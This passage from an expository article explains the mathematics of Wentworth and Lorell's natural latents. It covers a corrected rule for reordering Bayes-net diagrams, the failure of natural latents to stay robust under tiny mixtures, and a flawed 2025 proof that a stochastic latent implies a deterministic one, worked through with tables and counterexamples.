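Wentworth identified the first reordering as the step that fails. Oli replied that this step seemed to follow the published rule, and that the same rule would turn A → B ← C into A ← B ← C, which is a different claim. Wentworth agreed that the rule lacked some constraints and called this "a mistake on my part".

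A copy stored on 20 May 2024 contains the whole exchange, so it took place within about six months of the post's publication. In an undated note beside the rule, Wentworth says the rule is wrong, thanks Oli for helping to find the error, and adds that the rule is still correct when no arrows enter the subgraph. The note was still there, unchanged, in a copy of *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* stored in August 2026, along with Wentworth's remark that "I haven't worked out the most general version".

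### When reordering is safe

The corrected rule has a short proof. Suppose that S is a complete subgraph and that no arrow enters it from outside. Then the parents of each variable in S are exactly the members of S that come before it, so by the chain rule the factors for S multiply to the joint distribution P(S). Any other order also gives P(S). Variables outside S keep the same parents, so their factors do not change. Reordering S therefore leaves the factored distribution unchanged, and the error stays exactly the same.

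Arrows from outside the group S are harmless if every variable in S has the same outside parents W. The factors then multiply to P(S|W), which can again be expanded in any order. The three-bit counterexample violates this condition because C has an arrow to B but not to A.

Wentworth first suggested in the thread adding arrows to make up for the ones that enter the group. This works, but the extra arrows can remove the claim that made the diagram useful. In Oli's step 2, X1 has arrows to X2 and Λ but not to Λ′. Reversing Λ′ → Λ safely requires adding an arrow from X1 to Λ′. The diagram then has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it is true of any distribution and no longer encodes the redundancy assumption.

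Oli suggested a more general criterion from Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl's 1990 paper, *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*. At first Oli took it to mean that a reordering must preserve every collider. Wentworth objected that two complete diagrams over the same variables are always equivalent, even when their colliders differ. Oli briefly worried that both of the sound proofs were now invalid, then withdrew the comment. Verma and Pearl's criterion counts a collider X → Y ← Z only if no arrow joins X and Z. If an arrow does join them, the diagram does not imply that X and Z are independent, whether or not Y is known, so reversing an arrow cannot break such an independence.

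By this criterion, two diagrams hold for exactly the same distributions if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders with unconnected parents. Reordering a complete subgraph never changes which pairs are connected, so it adds no error whenever it neither creates nor destroys such a collider. In every other case, some distribution fits the old diagram exactly but not the new one. This gives the general version that Wentworth's note leaves open, at least for reorderings that add no arrows.

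### The reorderings in the main proof

Each reordering in the proofs from the thread and the previous section can be checked against the condition in Wentworth's note.

| Proof | Reordered group | Arrows into the group from outside | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central theorem, first half | Λ, X2, Λ′ | None; X1 only receives an arrow from Λ | Yes |
| Central theorem, mirror image | Λ, X1, Λ′ | None; X2 only receives an arrow from Λ | Yes |
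| Central theorem, last line | Λ, Λ′ | None; X only receives an arrow from Λ | Yes |
| Oli's proof without stitching | X1, X2, Λ | None; Λ′ only receives an arrow from X2 | Yes |
| Oli's stronger claim, step 2 | X2, Λ′, Λ | From X1 to X2 and to Λ | No |
| Oli's stronger claim, step 3 | X1, X2, Λ | None; Λ′ receives arrows from X2 and Λ | Yes |

The last line of the central theorem changes Λ′ ← Λ → X to Λ′ → Λ → X, which only swaps the order of the two latents.

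*Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* gives the proof for n observables and puts Λ′ first instead of Λ, but neither difference matters here. For each observable Xi, the proof treats Λ, Λ′ and all the other observables as one node. Only Xi is outside this group, and its only arrow comes from Λ. All n reorderings pass for the same reason, and either Λ or Λ′ can come first because no arrows enter the group.

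The arrow that the proof adds from Λ to Λ′ just before the reordering is essential. Without it, the only complete subgraph containing both X2 and Λ′ is the pair itself, and Λ has an arrow into X2 from outside the pair. Swapping the pair would turn Λ → X2 → Λ′ into Λ → X2 ← Λ′, which implies that the two latents are independent. If Λ, X2 and Λ′ are all the same fair bit, the original chain holds exactly, but the new graph is off by a full bit. The rule as first published also allowed this swap, though Wentworth and Lorell's proof never makes it.

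So the central theorem survived with its bound unchanged, because the reordering adds no error when it is valid. The algebraic proofs in the previous section also support the theorem, without using diagrams or reordering anything. Another commenter on the post reports proving the result without diagrams, from memory over two or three days, using the graphoid axioms, which are standard rules for manipulating statements of conditional independence. That proof started from a slightly different version of the assumptions and had weaker error bounds.

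### The Bookkeeping Theorem

In October 2024 Wentworth posted a comment on *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* that replaced the list of bookkeeping rules with one theorem. This Bookkeeping Theorem is the general rule from the previous section: if every distribution that factors exactly over a diagram G also factors exactly over G′, then any distribution's error on G′ is at most its error on G.

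The proof in the previous section left one fact unproved, which Wentworth and Lorell call the factorization transfer rule. If a distribution Q factors exactly over a diagram, then the error of P on that diagram is at most D(P‖Q). For example, someone might model die rolls as independent when they are weakly correlated. If the model is within ε bits of the true distribution, then the rolls are independent to within ε bits.

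To prove the transfer rule, put the variables in an order that fits the diagram, and write pa(i) for the parents of Xi and X<i for all the variables before it. Because Q factors over the diagram, Q(Xi|X<i) = Q(Xi|pa(i)). Multiplying and dividing by P(Xi|pa(i)) inside the logarithm splits the divergence into two sums:

D(P‖Q) = Σ E[ log P(Xi|X<i) / P(Xi|pa(i)) ] + Σ E[ log P(Xi|pa(i)) / Q(Xi|pa(i)) ].

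The first sum is the error of P on the diagram. The second is a sum of average KL divergences, so it cannot be negative, and dropping it gives the rule.

The assumption of the Bookkeeping Theorem is also necessary, because a distribution that factors over G but not over G′ has zero error on G and positive error on G′. Checking the exact case is therefore enough to tell whether a step from one diagram to another is safe in the approximate case. The false rule fails this check, since the three bits A, B and C fit A → B ← C exactly but do not fit A ← B ← C.

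The other bookkeeping rules in the post hold. For example, an arrow can be added from Xj to Xk as long as it creates no loop. If a distribution factors over the original diagram, Xk is independent of Xj given Xk's parents, so P(Xk|pa(k)) = P(Xk|pa(k),Xj) and the distribution also factors over the new diagram. One commenter was bothered for months that the two diagrams are not equivalent, since some distributions factor only over the one with the extra arrow. The theorem only requires the implication to hold in the direction of the proof step. When it holds in both directions, the two errors are equal.

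The theorem applies only to steps that start from a single diagram. The Frankenstein and stitching rules combine several, so they need their own proofs and accounting of errors. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who reviewed the post for LessWrong's review of 2023, asked whether a full classification of such rules is possible. In a later comment, Kosoy made the question more precise by asking how hard it is computationally to decide whether one diagram follows from a given set of others. If a fixed set of basic moves could generate every valid inference within a suitable limit on the number of moves, a short list of moves would be enough to verify each one.

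### Smaller repairs

Oli's first attempt had also shown that the Frankenstein rule requires all the diagrams to be over the same set of variables, which the post implies but does not state. The mediation diagram has no Λ′, and the redundancy diagram has no Λ. Combining them directly gives the stitched diagram without an independence assumption, but in the coin-toss example that diagram has an error of 1 bit even though both starting diagrams are exact. The proof of the rule fails here because the error terms compare each variable with all the earlier ones. If a diagram leaves out Λ, its error terms don't measure how Λ′ depends on Λ.

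Another reader found that two averages were missing from the more detailed version of the Frankenstein bound, which splits each diagram's error into one term per variable. The term for Xi has to be

E[ D( P(Xi|X<i) ‖ P(Xi|pa(i)) ) ],

with an average over the values of the earlier variables. In the formula that splits the error, leaving out the average made one side a fixed number while the other side varied with the data. The second omission was in the limit that the bound places on each term. It made the condition stricter than necessary, since the limit would have had to hold for every possible value of the earlier variables. If a term is 1 bit in one case out of a thousand and zero otherwise, its average is only 0.001 bits, but without the average the limit would have to be a full bit. Wentworth accepted the correction, and the formulas in the post now include both averages. The same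 reader asked about a "swap rule" that the post listed but never explained, and Wentworth removed it from the list as a leftover from a draft.

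## What happens when two agents' predictions agree only approximately?

The theorems so far assume that Alice and Bob give exactly the same probability to every outcome. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition Agreement on Observables and state it as an equation with no error term, although their bounds allow mediation and redundancy to be approximate. Two agents who learned from different data will almost never meet this condition exactly.

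Wentworth's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, posted on 7 June 2024, gives a counterexample to a natural hope about approximate agreement. The hope was that if two agents' distributions are within ε bits of each other, measured by KL divergence, their natural latents should carry the same information about the data to within some multiple of ε.

### The million-bit channel

A channel takes in a random string X1 of N = 1,000,000 bits and puts out a string X2 of the same length. If the channel works, X2 is a copy of X1. If it is broken, X2 is a random string unrelated to X1. Call the first distribution P0 and the second Q0. Alice is almost sure that the channel works, and Bob is almost sure that it is broken, but each gives the other possibility a probability of δ = 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵:

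P = (1−δ) P0 + δ Q0 (Alice)

Q = δ P0 + (1−δ) Q0 (Bob)

If the strings match, Alice gave that pair a probability of about 2⁻ᴺ. Bob gave it about 2⁻⁵⁰ · 2⁻ᴺ, because in his model a match nearly always means that the channel worked. Alice's probability is therefore 2⁵⁰ times larger. If the strings differ, Bob's is larger by the same factor. So D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) are both about 50 bits.

Alice can use X1 itself as a latent. It is an exact mediator, and the first observable determines it exactly. Its only error is what X2 leaves unknown about it, which is

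H(X1|X2) ≈ δN + h(δ),

where h(δ) is the entropy of an event with probability δ. The first term is the chance that the channel is broken times the million bits Alice then lacks. That comes to 10⁶/2⁵⁰, or about 2⁻³⁰ bits, roughly a billionth of a bit. The second term is thousands of times smaller.

Bob can use a constant as his latent. Its redundancy errors are zero, and its mediation error is the mutual information between X1 and X2 under Q, which is again about δN, or 2⁻³⁰ bits.

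Both agents therefore have an excellent natural latent, but Alice's contains a million bits of information about the data and Bob's contains none. Both latents are functions of the data, so the errors are the same by the deterministic standard, and the simpler deterministic theory has the same problem.

The central theorem, that a mediator carries whatever a redund tells about the data, compares two latents under one distribution. Under either agent's distribution, only one of these two latents is natural:

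| Latent | Distribution | Mediation error (bits) | Larger redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | Alice's | 0 | 2⁻³⁰ |
| X1 | Bob's | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Empty | Alice's | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Empty | Bob's | 2⁻³⁰ | 0 |

In general, suppose the strings have N bits and each agent gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻ᴹ. The KL divergence is about M bits in either direction, the errors are about N/2ᴹ bits, and the latents differ by N bits. If N is much larger than M but much smaller than 2ᴹ, the latents are nearly perfect but differ by far more bits than the divergence. With M = 50 and N = 2⁴⁰, the errors are about 0.001 bits, the divergence is about 50 bits, and the latents differ by about a trillion bits.

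### Is 50 bits a small difference?

Wentworth concedes in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* that P and Q are intuitively very different distributions, so KL divergence may be the wrong measure of how close they are. Wentworth is reluctant to abandon it because it fits the methods of information theory and thermodynamics that the later theory is meant to use.

The failure does not depend on the divergence being as large as 50 bits. A small change to the example makes the divergence as small as one likes. Suppose the channel is off 99.9% of the time, when both ends show a blank. Alice and Bob agree about this but disagree as before about what happens when the channel is on. The divergence falls to 0.05 bits and the errors fall by the same factor of 1,000, but Alice's latent still carries 1,000 bits more than Bob's on average. The two latents agree whenever the channel is off,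 so the difference might not matter to an agent who only cares about being right most of the time.

Several readers doubted that the behavior is a fault. One compared it to a short paper reporting a decisive experiment between two theories of the brain, which takes few bits to read but can rightly change which concepts a researcher uses. Another reader expected something like phase changes, where a small change in conditions has a large effect, but hoped that such points would be rare. It is unclear whether two agents with ordinary, overlapping experience ever differ the way Alice and Bob do here.

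### Choosing a better latent

Some natural latents are less affected by the change of distribution than others. Wentworth suggests drawing a new X1 from its distribution given X2, drawing a new X2 from its distribution given X1, and using the two draws together as the latent. For Alice the draws are nearly always copies of the message, and for Bob they are nearly always noise. The amount of information the latent contains about the data still differs by about a million bits between the two agents. But if both agents are given the same value of the latent, their inferences about the data differ by only about 100 bits on average.

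An addendum of 9 July 2024 extends this to any two distributions, with a bound that grows with the number of observables n. Wentworth calls the bound mediocre. The chain rule shows why such a bound exists. For the data X and the resampled latent Λ together,

D(P(X,Λ)‖Q(X,Λ)) = D(P‖Q) + Σ E[ D( P(Xi|the others) ‖ Q(Xi|the others) ) ] ≤ (n+1) D(P‖Q),

because each term of the sum is at most D(P‖Q). The left side also counts the agents' disagreement about how likely each value of Λ is. Leaving that out only lowers it, so their average disagreement about X given Λ obeys the same limit. For the channel the limit is 150 bits.

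One reader suggested that a realistic agent would keep a separate latent for each hypothesis, along with probabilities over the hypotheses, instead of looking for a single latent over the whole mixture. For the channel, this means letting Λ be the message if the two strings match and a blank if they don't. Under either agent's distribution, someone who sees one string is unsure only whether the other matches, so each redundancy error is h(δ), about 2⁻⁴⁴ bits. The mediation error is negligible. This is a better natural latent than either of the original two, and Alice and Bob can both use it with the same definition. It still carries a million bits for Alice and almost none for Bob, because they expect different values of it.

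### Latents that stay natural as the weights change

On 22 August 2024 Wentworth posted a positive result about mixtures, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*. It was motivated by the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car. The result concerns a mixture P = Σ αj Pj of several distributions over the same observables X, and a latent Λ defined by a fixed P(Λ|X). If the latent stays natural when the weights αj change, it should also be natural for each component Pj.

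A reader's example is a trading firm that averages several models of closing share prices. Given certain "market factors", the prices are roughly independent, and either half of the shares is enough to estimate those factors. If this holds however the firm weights its models, every model must take the market factors into account. If one model draws each price at random, the two halves will give unrelated estimates under that model, and the result will fail as that model's weight rises.

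*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* gives two versions of the theorem. In one, the errors are at most ε for every choice of weights. The conclusion follows immediately, since one can put all the weight on a single component. Wentworth calls this version trivial, but it distinguishes the latents in the channel example. If the working channel has weight α, the redundancy error of X1 is about (1−α)N and the mediation error of the empty latent is about αN. Each error reaches a million bits at one end of the range of α. The message-or-blank latent never has an error above 1 bit, and its errors are essentially zero for each component.

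The other version makes a weaker assumption, which is that the errors are at most ε at one set of weights and their slope with respect to the weights is zero there. The error under component j is then at most ε/αj.

For redundancy this is correct, and the proof doesn't use the slope. The mixture's redundancy error is a weighted average, over the components, of how badly the mixture's rule for predicting Λ from Xi performs under each. Each component's own rule performs at least as well on that component. The weighted errors αjεj therefore sum to at most ε, so each εj is at most ε/αj. In the channel example, X1 has an error of 2⁻³⁰ bits under Alice's mixture, and the broken channel has a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰. The bound allows an error of about a million bits under the broken channel, and the actual error is about that large.

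For mediation, however, the claim is false if the slope only has to be zero at a single point. Let X1 and X2 be fair bits that always match under one component and always differ under the other. At equal weights the mixture makes them independent, so a constant latent has no error of any kind. Its mediation error at weight α is 1 − h(α), which has zero slope at α = 1/2. Every assumption holds with ε = 0, yet the constant has a mediation error of 1 bit under each component. The published proof goes wrong after applying Jensen's inequality, when it replaces a sum of logarithms, all averaged under the same component, with KL divergences. That step would require averaging each logarithm under its own component.

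The post describes the slope as "(locally) zero", which could also mean zero over a whole range of weights. With finitely many outcomes, an error that is constant over such a range is constant at all weights, so this reading gives the trivial version again.

A weaker bound needs no condition on the slope. If J records which component the data came from, then

I(X1;X2|Λ,J) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(J).

The left side is the weighted average of the components' mediation errors. With two components, H(J) is at most 1 bit, and the example with two bits reaches that limit. One bit matters little for a latent that holds a million, but the example shows that a small error for the mixture doesn't guarantee small errors for its components.

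### A limit on scope and an error in a proof

The counterexample with matching and differing bits satisfies all the assumptions of the theorem but violates its conclusion, as with the false reordering rule of 2023, so any proof of the theorem must contain a mistake. The million-bit channel violates an assumption of the central theorem, so it doesn't cast doubt on the proof. It refutes a stronger theorem that Wentworth and Lorell wanted but had not claimed to have proved. The central theorem also doesn't rely on the mixture result.

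In the March 2025 write-up, Wentworth and Lorell's proof needs exact agreement at the step where Bob adds Alice's latent to his own model by copying its rule P(Λ|X). Since both agents have the same P(X), the copied latent has the same errors as the original. If P(X) differs between them, the errors may differ too. In one example, Alice's latent is X1, and its redundancy error is 2⁻³⁰ bits in her model but a million bits in Bob's.

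The abstract of the September 2025 paper says that the theorems are robust to error "in the natural latent conditions", meaning mediation and redundancy. That wording is accurate, but a reader could easily think it also covers differences between the agents' predictions. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (October 2024) calls this problem "the main remaining loophole" and remarks that two agents could in principle settle such differences by experiment. One use of the original channel is nearly always enough, since it gives about 50 bits of evidence, but the agents may have to wait if the channel is usually off.

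Wentworth repeated the limitation in September 2025, in replies to readers of the paper. One reader had pointed out how useful a version of the theorems for approximate agreement would be. An AI system far more capable than people would predict most things somewhat better than they do, and such a version would still guarantee a translation between its concepts and theirs wherever its advantage was small. Wentworth agreed, and said that the theorems are not always robust to approximate agreement but that a version based on Solomonoff induction is.

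### The version based on Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones exponentially more weight. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* carries the theory over to this setting by replacing entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x. The observables are now particular strings x1, ..., xn, and a latent is a string too. The conditions become:

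- Mediation: Λ, together with one extra string for each observable, is within ε bits of the shortest description of all the data in that form.
- Redundancy: for each observable separately, Λ′ and one extra string are within ε′ bits of the shortest description of that observable.

The theorem then says that a short program computes Λ′ from Λ:

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)).

If both latents are natural, a short program can compute either one from the other. The proof follows the diagrams of the deterministic version.

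A difference in the agents' starting assumptions now adds only as many bits as it takes to describe that difference. Suppose the two strings turn out to match. Bob thought this very unlikely, but he can still record that x2 is a copy of x1 in about 50 bits, instead of using a million to write out x2. Both agents then find that the message is the latent. In a comment on *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, Wentworth explains that the divergence between the agents' priors, in bits, is added to the error terms. Similarly, if the agents use different programming languages, the error terms grow by the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

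The Solomonoff version relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which cannot be computed, and its logarithmic term and unstated constants make the theorem of little use for short strings. A reviewer noted that the post has no rigorous examples and no proof that such latents exist. The agents must also share their data and any background knowledge they use in their descriptions. A reader of the 2025 paper objected for this reason that the Solomonoff version hardly avoids the problem. It covers agents who start with different expectations and then see the same strings, as Alice and Bob do, but not agents whose predictions differ because they have seen different things.

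## How was the 2025 proof that a deterministic latent always exists meant to work?

Wentworth and Lorell's theory had a stochastic version and a deterministic one, and they wanted to know whether they would lose anything by working only with the deterministic version. The stochastic-to-deterministic theorem would settle this open question. It states that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with errors at most a constant times larger.

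### What the theorem was for

A reader of the 2025 proof suggested an everyday example. In the cold, a mirror may fog up and a person may get goose pimples. Someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing more about the skin from the mirror, so the temperature is a mediator. Someone who has seen the mirror learns little more about the temperature from the skin, and vice versa, so the temperature is also a redund. But someone who has seen both still doesn't know the exact temperature.

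Suppose a thermometer has eight cold and eight warm readings, all equally likely. Goose pimples on the skin (X1) and fog on the mirror (X2) appear when it is cold and not when it is warm, but each sign is independently wrong one time in a thousand. As a stochastic natural latent, the temperature has a mediation error of zero and redundancy errors of 0.0094 bits each. Its redundancy errors by the deterministic standard are 3.01 bits each, because neither sign helps to tell one cold reading from another. The coarser latent "cold or warm" has deterministic errors of only 0.0114 bits. According to the theorem, some such replacement always exists.

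Wentworth and Lorell wanted the replacement because deterministic latents give cleaner guarantees. In the earlier write-up of their theorems, which used stochastic latents, they could guarantee only that Alice's latent is a stochastic function of Bob's, meaning that someone who knows Bob's latent can draw a value for Alice's with the right probabilities. Even that guarantee applied to a resampled copy. If Alice's latent is deterministic, Bob's nearly determines its actual value. Wentworth and Lorell knew this at the time, but cared more about keeping the results general enough to apply to real systems.

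Stochastic latents are easier to test for in data. The three errors are I(X1;X2|Λ), I(Λ;X1|X2) and I(Λ;X2|X1), and each is the information that two of the variables share given the third. The conditions are therefore symmetric in Λ, X1 and X2. A researcher can search a dataset for three measured variables that each mediate between the other two, and any one of them is then a stochastic natural latent over the others. Under the theorem, finding such a triple would also guarantee that a nearly deterministic latent exists.

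### The bounty of April 2025

On 21 April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that if two observables have a latent whose three stochastic errors are at most ε, they also have a latent whose deterministic errors are roughly ε. They would accept 2ε or 3ε, and would use their judgement about anything much larger. The bound had to go to zero with ε, and it had to hold for large errors as well as small ones. A counterexample might earn part of the money if it ruled out any theorem along these lines.

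In the exact case, the block label can replace any noisy natural latent, which suggested that a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a noisy one does. With small errors, there may be no blocks to label. This happens with two batches of die rolls, because every combination of rolls is possible.

For the die, the obvious approach is to round the bias, which lowers the redundancy errors but raises the mediation error. A proof using this approach would have to show that every possible distribution has a cutoff that keeps both kinds of error near ε. Wentworth thought the approach was promising, but nobody in the discussion completed the proof.

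One reader searching for a counterexample found a case where the latent is a single fair bit, which leaves nothing to round. Each observable is a copy of the bit that is wrong 10% of the time. The mistakes tend to coincide, so both copies are wrong about 5% of the time, instead of the 1% expected if the mistakes were independent. The bit's largest stochastic error is 0.091 bits. The bit itself, a constant, and a copy of either observable all have an error more than five times as large by the deterministic standard. Another reader searched and found a better candidate, which is 1 when both observables are 1 and 0 otherwise. Its largest error is about two and a half times the stochastic one. The example showed that the best replacement need not be a coarser version of the original latent, but it did not refute the conjecture.

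Wentworth and Lorell worked on the problem themselves for most of the next four months. They published what they believed was a proof in two posts, on 21 and 22 August 2025, and closed the bounty.

### The resampling theorem

The post of 21 August, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, concerns a latent Λ that is a redund to within ε:

I(Λ;X1|X2) ≤ ε and I(Λ;X2|X1) ≤ ε.

Now replace Λ by a fresh draw Λ′ from P(Λ|X2). Since the draw uses only X2, the error I(Λ′;X1|X2) is exactly zero. The theorem claims that the other redundancy error stays small:

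I(Λ′;X2|X1) ≤ 9ε.

It also assumes that every combination of values of X1, X2 and Λ has positive probability, which keeps all the KL divergences finite.

In the mirror example, Λ′ is a temperature drawn at random according to how probable each temperature is given the mirror. Once the mirror is known, the skin gives no further information about Λ′. Given the skin alone, the mirror adds 0.0180 bits of information about Λ′. That is 1.9 times the original error of 0.0094 bits, within the factor of nine.

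Intuitively, if both observables carry nearly the same information about Λ, a value of Λ drawn given one of them should look much like a value drawn given both. This is hard to prove because the approximation errors are KL divergences, which do not obey the triangle inequality. Wentworth and Lorell's proof tries to get around this in three steps.

**Step 1: shrink the errors.** Let Γ equal Λ with probability p and otherwise equal a constant that Λ never takes. A coin toss independent of the data decides which. When the constant comes up, Γ gives no information about the data, and otherwise it gives exactly what Λ does. So

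I(Γ;X2|X1) = p · I(Λ;X2|X1),

and the same factor applies to the error I(Γ;X1|X2) and to the errors after resampling. With p = 0.001, all of them shrink a thousandfold and their ratios stay the same. If some distribution broke the 9ε bound, shrinking it would therefore give another that broke the bound with errors as small as one likes. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that they only had to prove the bound for arbitrarily small errors.

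**Step 2: replace KL divergence by a true distance.** The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions is Σ(√P − √Q)². Its square root is the ordinary straight-line distance between the lists of values √P and √Q, so it does obey the triangle inequality. To connect it to KL divergence, write δ = √P − √Q and expand, using natural logarithms:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P (ln P − 2 ln(√P − δ)) ≈ Σ (2√P δ + δ²).

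Both distributions sum to 1, which forces Σ 2√P δ to equal Σ δ². This leaves

D(P‖Q) ≈ 2 Σ (√P − √Q)².

For a fair coin and one that lands heads 51% of the time, both sides of the approximation are 0.000200. Squared Hellinger distance is never larger than KL divergence, so √P and √Q must be close together when the errors are small. Wentworth and Lorell inferred from this that the approximation becomes exact as the errors shrink. That inference later turned out to be invalid for the distributions that step 1 produces, as the next section explains.

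**Step 3** bounds the error by adding up three short distances. For fixed values of X1 and X2, the error measures how far the distribution of Λ′ given both observables, which is P(Λ|X2), is from its distribution given X1 alone. The proof gets from the first distribution to the second in three moves, one for each distance.

| From | To | Why the distance is short |
|---|---|---|
| P(Λ\|X2) | P(Λ\|X1,X2) | I(Λ;X1\|X2) is at most ε |
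| P(Λ\|X1,X2) | P(Λ\|X1) | I(Λ;X2\|X1) is at most ε |
| P(Λ\|X1) | P(Λ′\|X1) | Averaging cannot increase the first distance |

The last row follows from the convexity of squared Hellinger distance. Averaging P(Λ|X1,X2) over X2 given X1 produces P(Λ|X1). The same average of P(Λ|X2) produces P(Λ′|X1), because Λ′ is resampled from P(Λ|X2). By Jensen's inequality, the squared distance between these two averages is at most the average squared distance between the original distributions.

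Each squared distance is at most ε/2 on average, because the KL divergence is twice the squared distance. By the triangle inequality the whole path has length at most 3√(ε/2). Squaring this and doubling it to return to KL divergence gives

2 · (3√(ε/2))² = 9ε.

Wentworth and Lorell also searched numerically for the worst case. The largest resampled error they reported was about four times the sum of the two original redundancy errors. This is within the proof's limit, which is five times the sum if the two errors are kept separate in step 3. The post gives the limit as 4.5, but that follows only when the two errors are equal. They hoped to improve 9ε to 4ε by bounding the distance from P(Λ|X2) to P(Λ|X1) directly, which would remove one of the three moves. When they also counted the original mediation error, the resampled error was at most roughly the sum of the three original errors. If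 that held in general, a natural latent with errors of at most ε would keep its redundancy to within 3ε.

Jeremy Gillen commented under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that step 1 "feels like magic", which made it somewhat suspicious, though the rest of the proof made sense. Gillen asked how the authors had come up with the trick. Wentworth replied that they had already worked out the geometry for small errors, as a first test before attempting a general proof. Separately, Wentworth had been looking for ways to change a latent that would move it from one allowed combination of errors to another, and mixing it with a constant was almost the first thing to try. Combining this with the geometry gave the proof.

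### From resampling to a deterministic latent

The next day's post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists"), uses the resampling theorem to prove the conjecture. The proof starts from a latent Λ whose three stochastic errors are all at most ε, and again assumes that every combination of values is possible.

**Resample.** Draw Λ′ from P(Λ|X2) as before. This makes I(Λ′;X1|X2) zero, and the resampling theorem limits I(Λ′;X2|X1) to 9ε. The mediation error also needs a limit, since the fresh draw may no longer account for all the dependence between X1 and X2. Here Wentworth and Lorell use the symmetry of the three conditions. The new joint distribution can be written in two ways:

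P(X1,X2) P(Λ|X2) = P(X2,Λ) P(X1|X2).

On the right-hand side, Λ is unchanged and X1 is resampled, so one can treat X1 as the latent and X2 and Λ as the observables. In these roles X1 is a redund to within ε, because its two redundancy errors are I(X1;Λ|X2) and the old mediation error, I(X1;X2|Λ). Applying the resampling theorem again shows that the new mediation error is at most 9ε.

Only this stage of the argument uses the resampling theorem, which produces both nines in the final result. Without the theorem, the errors of the latent that enters the next stage would have no bound.

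A latent is Pareto-minimal if no other latent reduces one of the three errors without increasing another. Wentworth and Lorell take a Pareto-minimal latent with no error larger than the corresponding error of Λ′. It must still have I(Λ;X1|X2) = 0, since an error cannot be negative, and its other two errors are still at most 9ε. The argument uses only the existence of this latent and does not construct it.

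To find out what such a latent looks like, they turn the three errors into a single quantity by giving them weights a, b and c:

a · I(X1;X2|Λ) + b · I(Λ;X2|X1) + c · I(Λ;X1|X2).

They then treat the Pareto-minimal latent as the minimum of this sum for some choice of weights, which lets them use calculus.

**Use the first-order conditions.** At a minimum, shifting a little probability from one value of the latent to another cannot lower the sum. For each x = (x1,x2), this means that the expression

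a log[ P(x1,x2|λ) / (P(x1|λ) P(x2|λ)) ] + b log[ P(λ|x) / P(λ|x1) ] + c log[ P(λ|x) / P(λ|x2) ]

has the same value for every λ that can occur with x. In general this is hard to use. But when I(Λ;X1|X2) is zero, P(λ|x) equals P(λ|x2), so the last term vanishes and the others simplify. Take two values of the latent, λ and μ, that can both occur with the same x2. Subtracting the condition for one from the condition for the other leaves

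(a + b) log[ P(x1|λ) / P(x1|μ) ] = b log[ P(x2|λ) / P(x2|μ) ].

The left side depends only on x1 and the right side only on x2. All combinations of values are assumed to be possible, so both sides must be constant. P(x1|λ) is therefore the same multiple of P(x1|μ) for every x1. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so that multiple is 1, and the two values of the latent imply the same distribution for X1.

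Wentworth and Lorell then merge any two values of the latent that can occur with the same x2. The redundancy errors cannot rise, because the merged latent is a function of the original and so carries no more information. The mediation error doesn't change. When I(Λ;X1|X2) is zero, it equals H(X1|Λ) − H(X1|X2), and merging values that imply the same distribution for X1 leaves H(X1|Λ) unchanged.

Once all such merges are complete, no two remaining values can occur with the same x2. X2 then determines the latent exactly. If Δ is the merged latent, H(Δ|X1,X2) is zero, so the stochastic redundancy error has become a deterministic one:

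I(Δ;X2|X1) = H(Δ|X1) − H(Δ|X1,X2) = H(Δ|X1).

The final bounds are

- mediation: I(X1;X2|Δ) ≤ 9ε
- redundancy: H(Δ|X1) ≤ 9ε
- redundancy: H(Δ|X2) = 0.

The factor of nine is larger than the factors of two or three that the bounty had mentioned. Any improvement to the bound in the resampling theorem would have directly improved the final bound, since the later stages add no error.

In a reply under the post, Wentworth explained that the Pareto idea came from algebra, not from looking at examples. When they optimized latents numerically without first making one redundancy error zero, the results often lacked the structure the proof needs. While trying to simplify the first-order conditions, they noticed that setting one error to zero made these much easier. At that point they wrongly believed they had already proved that they could do this without loss. A reader who disliked the Pareto stage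 tried several simple changes to Λ′ to make it unnecessary, but none worked.

### The proof applied to the mirror

Wentworth also described how the proof would apply to the mirror and the goose pimples. One draws a temperature given the state of the mirror, improves it until it is Pareto-minimal, and merges the temperatures that imply the same chance of fog. This would probably give a latent with two values, one for temperatures at which the mirror fogs and one for the rest. Another reader added that this works only if goose pimples appear at about the same temperatures as fog. Otherwise goose pimples would be a poor guide to whether the mirror fogs.

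With the numbers from earlier in this section, the errors in bits are as follows.

| Latent | Mediation, I(X1;X2\|Λ) | Redundancy, I(Λ;X2\|X1) | Redundancy, I(Λ;X1\|X2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 | 0.0094 | 0.0094 |
| Temperature drawn from the mirror | 0.0086 | 0.0180 | 0 |
| State of the mirror | 0 | 0.0208 | 0 |
| A constant | 0.9792 | 0 | 0 |

The table also shows a gap in the Pareto stage, separate from the flaw in the resampling theorem. According to the proof, some function of the mirror's state has errors no larger than those in the second row. The mirror has only two states, so apart from renaming values, the only functions of its state are the state itself and a constant. The state has a redundancy error of 0.0208 bits, compared with 0.0180 in the second row, and the constant is a far worse mediator. Neither function does at least as well as the drawn temperature on all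 three errors, even though the example meets every assumption of the proof.

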